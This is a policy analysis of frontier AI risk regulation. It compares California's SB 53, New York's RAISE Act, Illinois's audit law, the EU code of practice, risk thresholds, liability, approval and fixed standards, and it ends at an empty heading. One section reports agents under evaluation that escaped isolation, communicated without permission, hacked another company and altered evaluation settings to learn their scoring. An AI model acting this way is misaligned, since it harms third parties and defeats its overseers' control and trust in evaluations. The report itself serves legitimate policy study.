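The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on large developers, meaning companies above its thresholds for both computing power and revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it uses outside assessors, though the law does not require it to use any.

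SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law doesn't specify how likely such an incident must be, so a developer that puts the chance at one in ten thousand has to decide for itself whether that is "material". Nor does SB 53 set a level of risk above which a developer can't release a model.

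State officials mainly receive information. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, amendments to the bill cut that maximum from $10 million and removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure.

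New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's wording, but some provisions are stricter. A developer must describe its methods "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise large developers at their expense, and it can issue rules that may make the duties more specific. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

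Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, but many of the main duties start in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Large developers will have to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The main difference from the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is that large developers must have an independent audit every year, starting in January 2028 at the earliest.

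| Law | Who assesses the risk | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the code | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer, giving reasons | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | The developer | The developer | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incidents, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
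| New York (from 2027) | The developer | The developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (from 2027, audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer | Independent auditors, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million |

American power companies once had similar freedom, and could avoid most of the rules by finding that none of their assets were critical. An AI developer that finds no serious risk still has to comply with the state laws, because coverage depends on computing power and revenue.

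All three states require a developer to comply with its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. This gives developers a reason to promise little. If one company promises to delay any model that fails a certain test, and another promises only to "consider" a delay, releasing a model that fails could break the law for the first company but probably not for the second. A company can also weaken its framework later. In California and New York, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission.

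### Stating the limit as a number

Regulators in some other industries state the acceptable risk as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed doing the same for AI. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm.

In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year, a failure at that rate would happen about once in 20 years. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death from each plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safety measures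 until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

A developer could apply a risk threshold directly by comparing each model's estimated risk with the limit. Koessler and her co-authors thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable for this comparison to determine whether a model's risk is acceptable. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which developers can test for more easily.

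An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by more than one in 10,000. Analysts estimate that 20 beginners a year would use the model to try to make a virus, and that one in 1,000 of those who succeeded in the laboratory would go on to cause an epidemic. The model may then raise a beginner's chance of success in the laboratory by no more than half a percentage point:

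20 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The capability threshold now has a reason behind it, and a critic can dispute each figure. If 200 people would try instead of 20, the permitted increase falls from half a percentage point to a twentieth of a point. Reliably detecting even a half-point increase would require a trial with tens of thousands of participants, far more than Active Site's had. A developer would therefore have to rely on indirect tests or use a wide safety margin.

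Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for risk thresholds. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a developer compare its precautions against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Otherwise it might accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. A threshold also means that risk estimates affect decisions, unlike the analyses that American agencies completed in the 1980s and then didn't use. And if a company chooses the threshold in advance, it can't wait until it sees a bad result and then decide that the result is tolerable.

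Koessler and colleagues also set out the difficulties. A company that can't change the risk limit may be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead. US Air Force staff had a similar incentive, because a low enough total spared them a tedious procedure. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safety and what to do about uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make these decisions. This seems right, because the public, who would bear the risk, can vote for the politicians who appoint a regulator but have no say in a company's framework.

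Governments and companies have adopted only part of the idea. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, but the agreement let them define the thresholds by capabilities instead of estimated risk. The EU code requires tiers based on capabilities and allows developers to add risk estimates. None of the three state laws requires a numerical limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers still mostly use capability thresholds. They add that these thresholds are poorly suited to harms that capability tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

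### Residual risk, marginal risk and a moving baseline

A limit also has to specify whether it applies to the risk before or after safeguards. Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and its safeguards prevent nine out of ten such catastrophes. The residual risk, which remains after safeguards, is then 0.1 per cent a year. Most industries where accidents can kill many people compare the residual risk with a fixed limit.

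Many AI developers judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the difference between its risk and some baseline. If a new model has a residual risk of 0.10 per cent and the developer's previous model had a residual risk of 0.08 per cent, the new model's marginal risk is 0.02 percentage points. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use several baselines, including human performance, the world at some earlier time, their own previous model and their competitors' models. The same model can therefore look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline.

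Marginal risk is sometimes the right thing to measure. If anyone can find a dangerous recipe in a library, a developer prevents little harm by stopping its model from repeating it. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, on the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall. However often they apply this principle, the accepted risk cannot rise.

The danger comes from allowing small increases. Suppose a developer regards any model as acceptable if it is no more than 20 per cent riskier than the last one. Starting from 0.1 per cent a year, and with each model using the full allowance, the risk grows as follows:

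| New models since the first | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | – |
| 1 | 0.12% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.62% | 20% |

The developer has followed its rule every time, but the tenth new model is six times as risky as the first. A fixed limit of 0.2 per cent would have stopped the fourth new model. Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" problem, and warn that competition can make it worse, since each company may use its rivals' latest models as the baseline.

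Measuring marginal risk can also miss harm that several companies cause together. If ten developers sell models that give criminals the same help, each can truthfully argue that its own model has a marginal risk of zero, because criminals could use the other nine. But the criminals would get no help if none of the developers sold these models.

SB 53 partly guards against this. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't exclude a risk on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot already provides the same information.

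The EU code allows more comparison with other models. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, though the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. To limit how far risk can rise through successive comparisons, the code requires the reference model to have passed a full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the code was published. There is no such limit on another exemption, which frees a model from the code's security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but more models will qualify for the exemption as the downloadable ones improve.

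### When other people bear the loss

Courtney's 1970s argument for measuring security risk concerned an organisation that paid for both its security measures and the losses if they failed. Such an organisation has good reason to choose a sensible limit on risk. The main objection to letting frontier developers choose their own limits is that most of the loss from a disaster would fall on other people.

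Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It saves $100 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. A company that would bear 80 per cent of the loss saves $80 million and buys it, but one that would bear 20 per cent saves only $20 million and, if it considers only its own money, does not. Even if the second company has estimated the risk perfectly, it accepts a risk that the other potential victims would not.

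The gap widens for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $5 billion contributed to $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most half a per cent of it. Doubling the damage would not change how much its owners could lose.

There are two reasons to doubt that developers will always set the limit too high. Owners of ordinary computer systems also put other people at risk, as a hospital does with its patients' records, so the difference from computer security is one of degree. Developers also don't receive all the benefits of their models. If a model helped to cure a disease, most of the gain would go to patients, and a developer that ignored this might be too cautious. But customers pay developers for many of the benefits, often within weeks of a release, while nobody charges developers for imposing a small chance of a catastrophe. The objection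 therefore seems sound for the worst harms, but weaker for ordinary ones that lead to complaints, lost customers and lawsuits.

### Evaluators, publicity, fines and reputation

Defenders of the current laws can reply that developers don't set their limits in private. The EU code normally requires outside evaluators to test a model before release, with enough access, computing power and time. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and outside its control. A developer may skip outside testing before release if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. When outside evaluators test a model after release, the developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. It also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in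 unusual cases.

In an expert survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62 to 87 per cent of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98 per cent thought such audits technically feasible. The survey did not measure whether audits have reduced risk in practice.

Outside evaluators can find that a model is more dangerous than its developer estimated, but the developer still decides how much danger is acceptable. The Illinois audits have the same weakness. They will confirm whether companies comply with "their own standards", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with low standards could therefore pass easily.

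Published frameworks address the limit more directly, because outsiders can compare companies' criteria and criticise the weakest. All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But companies may remove trade secrets and security details before publishing. The summaries of risks from internal use stay confidential, although a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. Some employees can report dangers without losing their jobs. In California, this protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, but legislators removed contractors from it.

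Fines could make a developer take other people's losses into account, but the American ones are too small to do so alone. A large developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. If delaying a model for a month would cost such a company $10 million in sales, it would save money by releasing the model and paying the fine. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to influence its decisions. But even a large fine affects the choice of limit only if the regulator is willing to object to the limit itself. A penalty for breaking its own framework gives a developer a reason to follow the limit it has set, but not to set a stricter one.

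Reputation can influence how much risk a developer accepts, even without official action. Business customers may avoid a developer whose models leak their data, and researchers may refuse to work for a company they consider reckless. This pressure works best for problems people can see and trace to one company. A developer that accepts a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year will most likely go ten years without one, and its public record will then look the same as that of a rival that accepts a risk of one in a million. Customers could tell the two apart only from frameworks and outside tests. Reputation can't replace those checks for rare disasters, though it can make companies take them more seriously.

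### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring them.

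The break-in shows how one company's choice can put another at risk. OpenAI decided how securely to isolate its agents, and Hugging Face, which had no part in that decision, suffered the attack. OpenAI was harmed too. According to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation. OpenAI may have underestimated what its agents could do, rather than knowingly accepting a high risk because others would bear the harm. In that case, a stricter limit on risk would have helped only if it came with a better estimate or a wider safety margin.

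The incident also happened during testing, so a criterion that a developer applies only when deciding whether to release a model would have come too late.

SB 53 covers this stage, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development and internal use. But its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Unless the break-in caused deaths, injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, it would count only if the agents had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI to subvert its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was about hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, but lawyers could still dispute whether unauthorised messages between agents were deceptive. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

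California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If the case reaches judgment, a court may have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough. SB 53 leaves that question largely to the developer's own framework.

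By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

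The EU code seems to fit the incident better than the Californian definition, because it requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days even if nobody is hurt. But The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not apply to such testing at all, because it exempts research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* confirms that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market.

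However, there are good arguments that the AI Act applies before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and the code covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. When a developer builds a model into its own system and uses that system only for internal processes, the model sometimes doesn't legally count as being on the market. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

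Whether the Act applies may depend on which models the agents used. If OpenAI was already selling those models in the EU, it would be hard to invoke the exemption for work "before they are placed on the market". If it had never released them, the lawyers' argument is much stronger, because Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of those models excludes any still in development. On that reading, a developer's duties would cover a model's development only once the model was for sale, which would be too late to prevent an accident during testing. Even if the Act applies, the break-in happened before the Commission could impose fines, which may limit what it can punish.

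Legislators had a reason to exempt research, since developers have to test for dangerous abilities to find them, and a law that made every alarming result an offence would discourage testing. California's exclusion serves the same purpose more narrowly, because it covers only the deceptive behaviour that an evaluation is designed to bring out. A developer doesn't have to report that deception as an incident, but it remains responsible for other dangerous things the model does during the test.

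## Risk-based rules compared with bans, licensing, liability and fixed standards

Most proposals for governing AI rely on precautions that companies take before anything goes wrong. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a debate dominated by preventive tools such as impact assessments and audits, with the EU's AI Act as an example. Supporters of scaling these precautions to the risk usually argue that officials have limited time and that worse harms call for stricter duties. They also argue that firms know their own systems best and that other industries have already learned to manage rare disasters.

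Legislators who reject this argument still have to deal with the same dangers. They could ban the technology, require approval for each model before its release, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or hold every developer to a fixed standard.

### Limited time and proportionate duties

The misdirected inspections that Hampton found support the premise about time, and a regulator overseeing thousands of companies that build products on AI models would face the same problem. But only a few companies train frontier models. An agency with 100 staff supervising ten developers could assign ten people to each, so ranking the developers by risk would save little work. The agency would be more likely to lack people who understand the models, and risk scores would not fix that shortage.

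Few people would hold a recipe service to the same requirements as software that ranks job applicants. But setting duties in proportion to risk requires a rough idea of the risk. Among the 77 people who forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak, the most worried quarter gave estimates at least 200 times as high as those of the least worried quarter. If spending on precautions should rise in proportion to the risk, the most worried quarter would want to spend at least 200 times as much.

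Tiers also create what Kaminski calls "cliff effects". Two hiring tools may differ only slightly in what they do, yet one needs a full risk management system while the other is exempt because it counts as a minor aid. A smoother scale would need finer estimates of risk, which regulators seldom have.

Harms that people can count also tend to get more attention than harms they can't. A victim of identity theft can point to a bank statement, but there is no similar record of lost dignity or independence. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber's example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk, in effect treating an unknown probability as zero.

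### Whether benefits can outweigh rights

Kaminski warns that because risk analysis counts harm across whole populations, officials may dismiss even immense harm to one person if the collective benefit is large enough. Suppose a bank's lending software saves its customers $20 million a year but wrongly refuses loans to 200 people because of their ethnicity, costing each of them $10,000. The benefits exceed the harm by $18 million. People who object to trading rights against benefits argue that the 200 have a claim on the bank that other customers' savings cannot cancel.

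An average can also hide harm that falls more heavily on one group. A system with a 2 per cent error rate may err for 1 per cent of the majority and 11 per cent of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. According to Kaminski, analysts have often judged acceptable risk by considering an average person, typically a white man.

The objection is convincing for discrimination, but some weighing of risks is still necessary. Human managers discriminate too, so refusing a hiring tool may leave some applicants worse off. And if everyone had a right not to face any risk of death from other people's activities, nobody could drive a car. A right against *unreasonable* risk is more plausible, but someone then has to decide which risks are unreasonable. Legislators can still prohibit some trade-offs and decide the rest by weighing risks. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives people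 rights and also scales companies' security duties to the risk.

### Repair or refusal

Kaminski's broadest criticism is that risk regulation tends to fix a technology so that people can use it, when it might be better not to use it. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, who calls this attitude "techno-correctionist", has studied software that helps judges choose a sentence by estimating how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. A developer managing the risks of such software would check its data and reduce its errors, but this would not settle whether a judge should sentence one person based on statistics about others.

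The AI Act shows that a risk-based law can include bans. It prohibits some practices outright, and legislators added more prohibitions in 2026. But the criticism does apply to the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, under which a developer keeps adding safeguards until it judges the risk acceptable. The developer's risk assessment starts from the plan to build the model, so people who think nobody should build a certain kind of model will have to persuade a legislature.

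### Policy choices that look technical

A developer usually knows its own model better than any official does. But Kaminski argues that risk regulation can blur the difference between knowing how a system behaves and having the authority to decide what behaviour is acceptable. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, calls it a "science charade" when experts present policy decisions as technical ones. In one of Kaminski's examples, regulators who had to work out safe doses for people from animal experiments settled on a factor of 100, which looked scientific but was largely a decision about how cautious to be.

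Fairness in hiring raises the same problem. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. In both groups, a tool accepts 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones. It will accept 52 people from group A and 31 from group B. The groups have equal error rates but different acceptance rates, and both rates could be equal only if the tool chose at random. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters. If a developer or a private standards body decides, voters may never hear about it.

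Publishing the numbers would help, because critics can dispute a factor of 100 more easily than a general promise to be careful. Officials accountable to voters could also choose the numbers. Both remedies are compatible with risk-based rules, but they limit how much legislators should leave to firms.

### What other industries can teach

Supporters of the approach often point to industries that have dealt with serious dangers for decades. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) compares AI with four fields and recommends borrowing from each. AI changes quickly, as financial markets do, and has adversaries, as computer security does. Its risks are as varied as those of a large enterprise, and they fall on society, as pollution does. A developer could copy banks by assigning each type of risk to one person and having those people meet as a committee.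 It could also employ internal and external auditors and assess several kinds of harm instead of one.

These suggestions are sensible, but they show only that AI developers can borrow ways of organising the work. They do not establish the broader premise, because they leave open whether the four fields have learned to prevent rare disasters. Banks, for example, had extensive risk management before the crisis of 2007–9. The article itself describes nuclear power as a poor model for AI because nuclear technology changes slowly.

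Kaminski adds that complex systems tend to produce many tiny losses and a few enormous ones. If human heights followed that pattern, most people would be very short, but a few would be a hundred feet tall. In such a system, a long record of small accidents would be weak evidence about the size of the next large one.

### Bans and pauses

The precautionary principle has no agreed definition, but its central idea is that officials should try to prevent serious harm even while the science is uncertain. Two American laws that Kaminski discusses required different levels of proof from regulators. The Delaney Clause of 1958 prohibited any food additive that research had linked to cancer, and officials did not have to estimate how many people would fall ill. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk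 before it could require tests or regulate the chemical, which could therefore stay on sale while the size of its risk was in doubt.

In 2023, scientists and people in the industry signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while experts developed shared safety protocols. A person could support that pause with only a rough view of the probability of a disaster. If the pause would cost the world $50 billion in delayed benefits, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $10 trillion, the pause is worth having when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. Supporters need to believe that the reduction is larger than that, but they don't need to know whether it is 1 point or 10. People who think that nobody may impose such a danger, however much a pause would cost, don't need even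 this rough estimate.

If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a ban harms people who would have benefited from the technology. They may never find out, as when a treatment reaches a patient a year later than it could have. A ban also makes mistakes harder to discover, because nobody gathers evidence from ordinary use. Regulators can reduce this problem with a "regulatory sandbox", in which a company tests a technology under supervision without the usual threat of enforcement.

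### Approval on the model of medicines

Approval before release also starts with a prohibition, but a firm can get it lifted by producing evidence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test a product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Drug companies, for example, test a new molecule on animals, then on healthy volunteers, then on patients, and send the results to the regulator. The regulator can still demand more trials or withdraw the drug after approving it.

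A regulator's power to refuse approval changes how firms behave long before it makes a decision. They test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. New drugs also earn more than old ones, so even a rich company wants a good reputation with the regulator for its next application.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this work for medicines. Frontier AI meets some of them badly:

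| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule that stays the same | A model that its developer retrains and connects to other software |
| Firms the regulator can identify | Patents and expensive trials make them known | Few developers, but many companies adapt their models |
| Harms that testers can list | Mostly familiar, such as liver damage | Partly unknown |
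| Tests that outsiders can see | Firms register a drug before testing it on people | Developers can run many tests privately |
| Development that is hard to hide | Health insurers pay only for recognised treatments | A developer can use a model internally before announcing it |

The best argument for approval regulation is that there are few frontier developers. In a preliminary essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) considers such regulation more feasible when there are fewer producers.

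A regulator that approves products before the public uses them needs a great deal of evidence, and tests can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug without a particular side effect, the rate of that side effect is probably below one in 1,000, but almost a thousand of the next million patients could still suffer it. Similarly, a million test conversations without a dangerous answer would be consistent with a rate of up to three in a million, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a billion conversations. This estimate also assumes that the testers behave like real users, some of whom will try to misuse the model. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, whereas doctors can stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be harmful.

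If the regulator wrongly refuses a product, would-be users lose its benefits. People harmed by a product it wrongly approved may be unable to sue. Kaminski cites *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case in which the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device ruled out injury claims under state law.

### Liability and the sunken barge

Under a pure liability system, a developer can release a model without permission but has to pay for certain harms that follow. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, argue for making liability the main way of regulating AI. They thought a draft of the AI Act had become too complex because it worked backwards from every possible harm. For example, the draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", but a developer could confirm this only with access to data that already met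 that standard.

Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability according to where a problem comes from and how often the system changes. If a car park uses AI to read number plates and the country introduces a new design of plate, the developer would be liable for failing to update the system. If someone gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator would bear the loss. A chatbot keeps changing in response to its users, so its developer and the company that offers it would be jointly liable for attempts to manipulate it. The developer and the company offering any continuously changing system would also have to correct unlawful output quickly, and the developer could not pass this duty on by contract.

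Kretschmer and colleagues favor liability but accept that society may still want to ban some AI in advance. Legislators have moved away from liability. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive, one of the two directives Kretschmer and colleagues discuss. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 also puts less emphasis on liability than the vetoed SB 1047.

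Judges in negligence cases have to assess risk too. The best-known test comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. Tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the barge breaking away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if:

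B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the short January days and the wartime traffic made careless handling of the barges foreseeable. He therefore held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours and had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The court had to assume how likely an unattended barge was to sink, because the sinking itself showed only that the chance was above zero. Suppose an attendant cost $10 a day and a sinking cost $25,000. If an unattended barge had a one-in-1,000 chance of sinking each day, the expected daily loss was $25 and the owner was negligent. If the chance was one in 5,000, the expected loss was $5 and the owner was not negligent.

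Under liability for negligence, a court therefore makes the official estimate of the risk after the harm. This helps because the court knows how the accident happened and what it cost, and has to consider only that accident instead of every possible one. But the court still has to guess the probability, and people who know that something happened tend to think it was likely. The barge's owner also needed an estimate beforehand, to decide whether an attendant was worth the money. Soo Hoo expected the threat of lawsuits to make companies collect data on their security risks so that they could justify such decisions.

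Strict liability goes further, because whoever causes harm has to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The court needs to establish who caused the loss and how large it was, but not how likely it had been. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes strict liability for developing frontier AI, as for keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. The developer would then have to estimate all the risks itself and pay for the losses if it was wrong.

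### When the loss is more than a developer can pay

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay in full, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Frontier developers generally know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Liability may also cost less to run, because courts have work to do only after an accident. But victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular model, and the worst harms could cost more than any developer could pay.

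In Hand's formula, L is the whole loss, not just the part a developer could pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. By Hand's test, it should spend up to $10 billion a year on a precaution that would prevent the disaster, but its owners stand to lose only $20 million a year on average.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thought that the largest technology companies could pay that sum themselves but that many AI start-ups could not. Some of the company figures are out of date. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion and was unsure whether it could raise $20 billion. Anthropic is now worth far more and could probably survive a $20 billion judgment, but it still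 could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

One proposed remedy is to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest a risk of a much larger one. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, objects that American courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so might be unconstitutional. Suitable accidents may also be hard to find, and the damages would give developers only a vague signal about what to change. The paper proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums that reflect their risk.

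Another of Trout's papers, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), takes nuclear power as its model. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for specified catastrophes, up to a legal cap, and nobody else would be liable for them. The cap and the ban on suing others make the risk easier to insure. Trout's 2025 article favours compulsory insurance for catastrophes alone, ideally through a specialised insurer that developers own jointly.

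Insurance again requires an estimate of the risk before any disaster happens, because the insurer has to set a premium. If the premium is too low, the developer has too little reason to be careful, and the insurer or the taxpayer may have to cover the shortfall.

Liability also gives developers too little reason to pay for safety research that helps everyone, as a supporter of AI liability acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. If a discovery would cost one developer $100 million and save it and nine others $30 million each in damages, it would be worth making, but the developer that paid for it would lose $70 million.

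### Fixed standards

Parker wanted organisations to show diligence by following recognised good practice rather than by calculating risks. Fixed standards make such practice a legal requirement. For example, a standard could require that no single employee be able to copy a model's weights. An inspector could check this without knowing how likely theft is.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven American systems of security standards, in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They describe four options for AI:

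- Congress could make standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models. Inspectors would visit, government testers would try to break in, and a new institute could suspend a developer's operations.
- Federal agencies could buy only from developers that meet the standards.
- The industry could run its own certification scheme.
- Developers could regulate themselves, with the government sharing intelligence and expertise.

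Mitch and colleagues expect compulsory standards to give the best protection, including against foreign governments, and to cost the industry most.

Even the compulsory option is partly risk-based. A developer would register its model, assess itself and get a tier based on the risk. The authors also advise policymakers to choose among the four options partly by how dangerous they think AI is. For instance, a standard that aims to stop foreign spies makes sense only if spies are likely enough to try. The people who write the standard make that judgment once, for every developer. If they overlook a method of attack, all developers may have the same weakness, and if they demand too much, all developers and their customers pay for security they don't need.

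Fixed standards are better suited to preventing the theft of models than their misuse, because security specialists have long experience of protecting valuable files, but nobody has a procedure that reliably makes a frontier model safe to use.

### Does every alternative hide a risk judgment?

Defenders of risk-based regulation can argue that its rivals depend on risk judgments too, and merely make them less openly. The alternatives differ in who makes the judgment and when:

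| Approach | What officials or courts must judge | When | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based rules | How likely and severe the harm is, at least roughly | Before the harm, with updates | Victims if the estimate is too low, developers and users if it is too high |
| Ban or pause | Whether the danger outweighs the benefits | Before the harm | People who would have benefited, or victims if the ban is too narrow |
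| Approval | Whether test results show an acceptable balance | Before each release | Would-be users after a wrong refusal, victims after a wrong approval |
| Negligence | Whether an omitted precaution was worth its cost | After the harm | Victims if the court wrongly excuses the developer, the developer if it wrongly blames it |
| Strict liability | Who caused the loss and how large it was | After the harm | The developer, then victims once its money runs out |
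| Fixed standard | Which threats to guard against, and how well | When officials write the standard | Victims if it is too weak, developers and customers if it is too strict |

The argument holds for most of these approaches, with two exceptions. First, a legislature may ban a practice because it is wrong in itself. A ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent, for example, doesn't depend on how often the images cause further harm. Second, under strict liability, the developer estimates the risk instead of the state. If the estimate is wrong, the developer must pay for the harm to victims, as far as its funds allow, even if it could persuade an official that the estimate was reasonable.

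Another problem with the argument is that some policies require more precise risk judgments than others. Supporters of a pause need to know only whether the risk is above or below a break-even point, while a regulator with five tiers has to place each system in the right one. Kaminski notes that nearly all law could count as risk regulation, since so many laws are meant to prevent harm. Every alternative involves risk in that broad sense, but this is no reason to prefer a law that makes developers estimate it.

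### Combining the approaches

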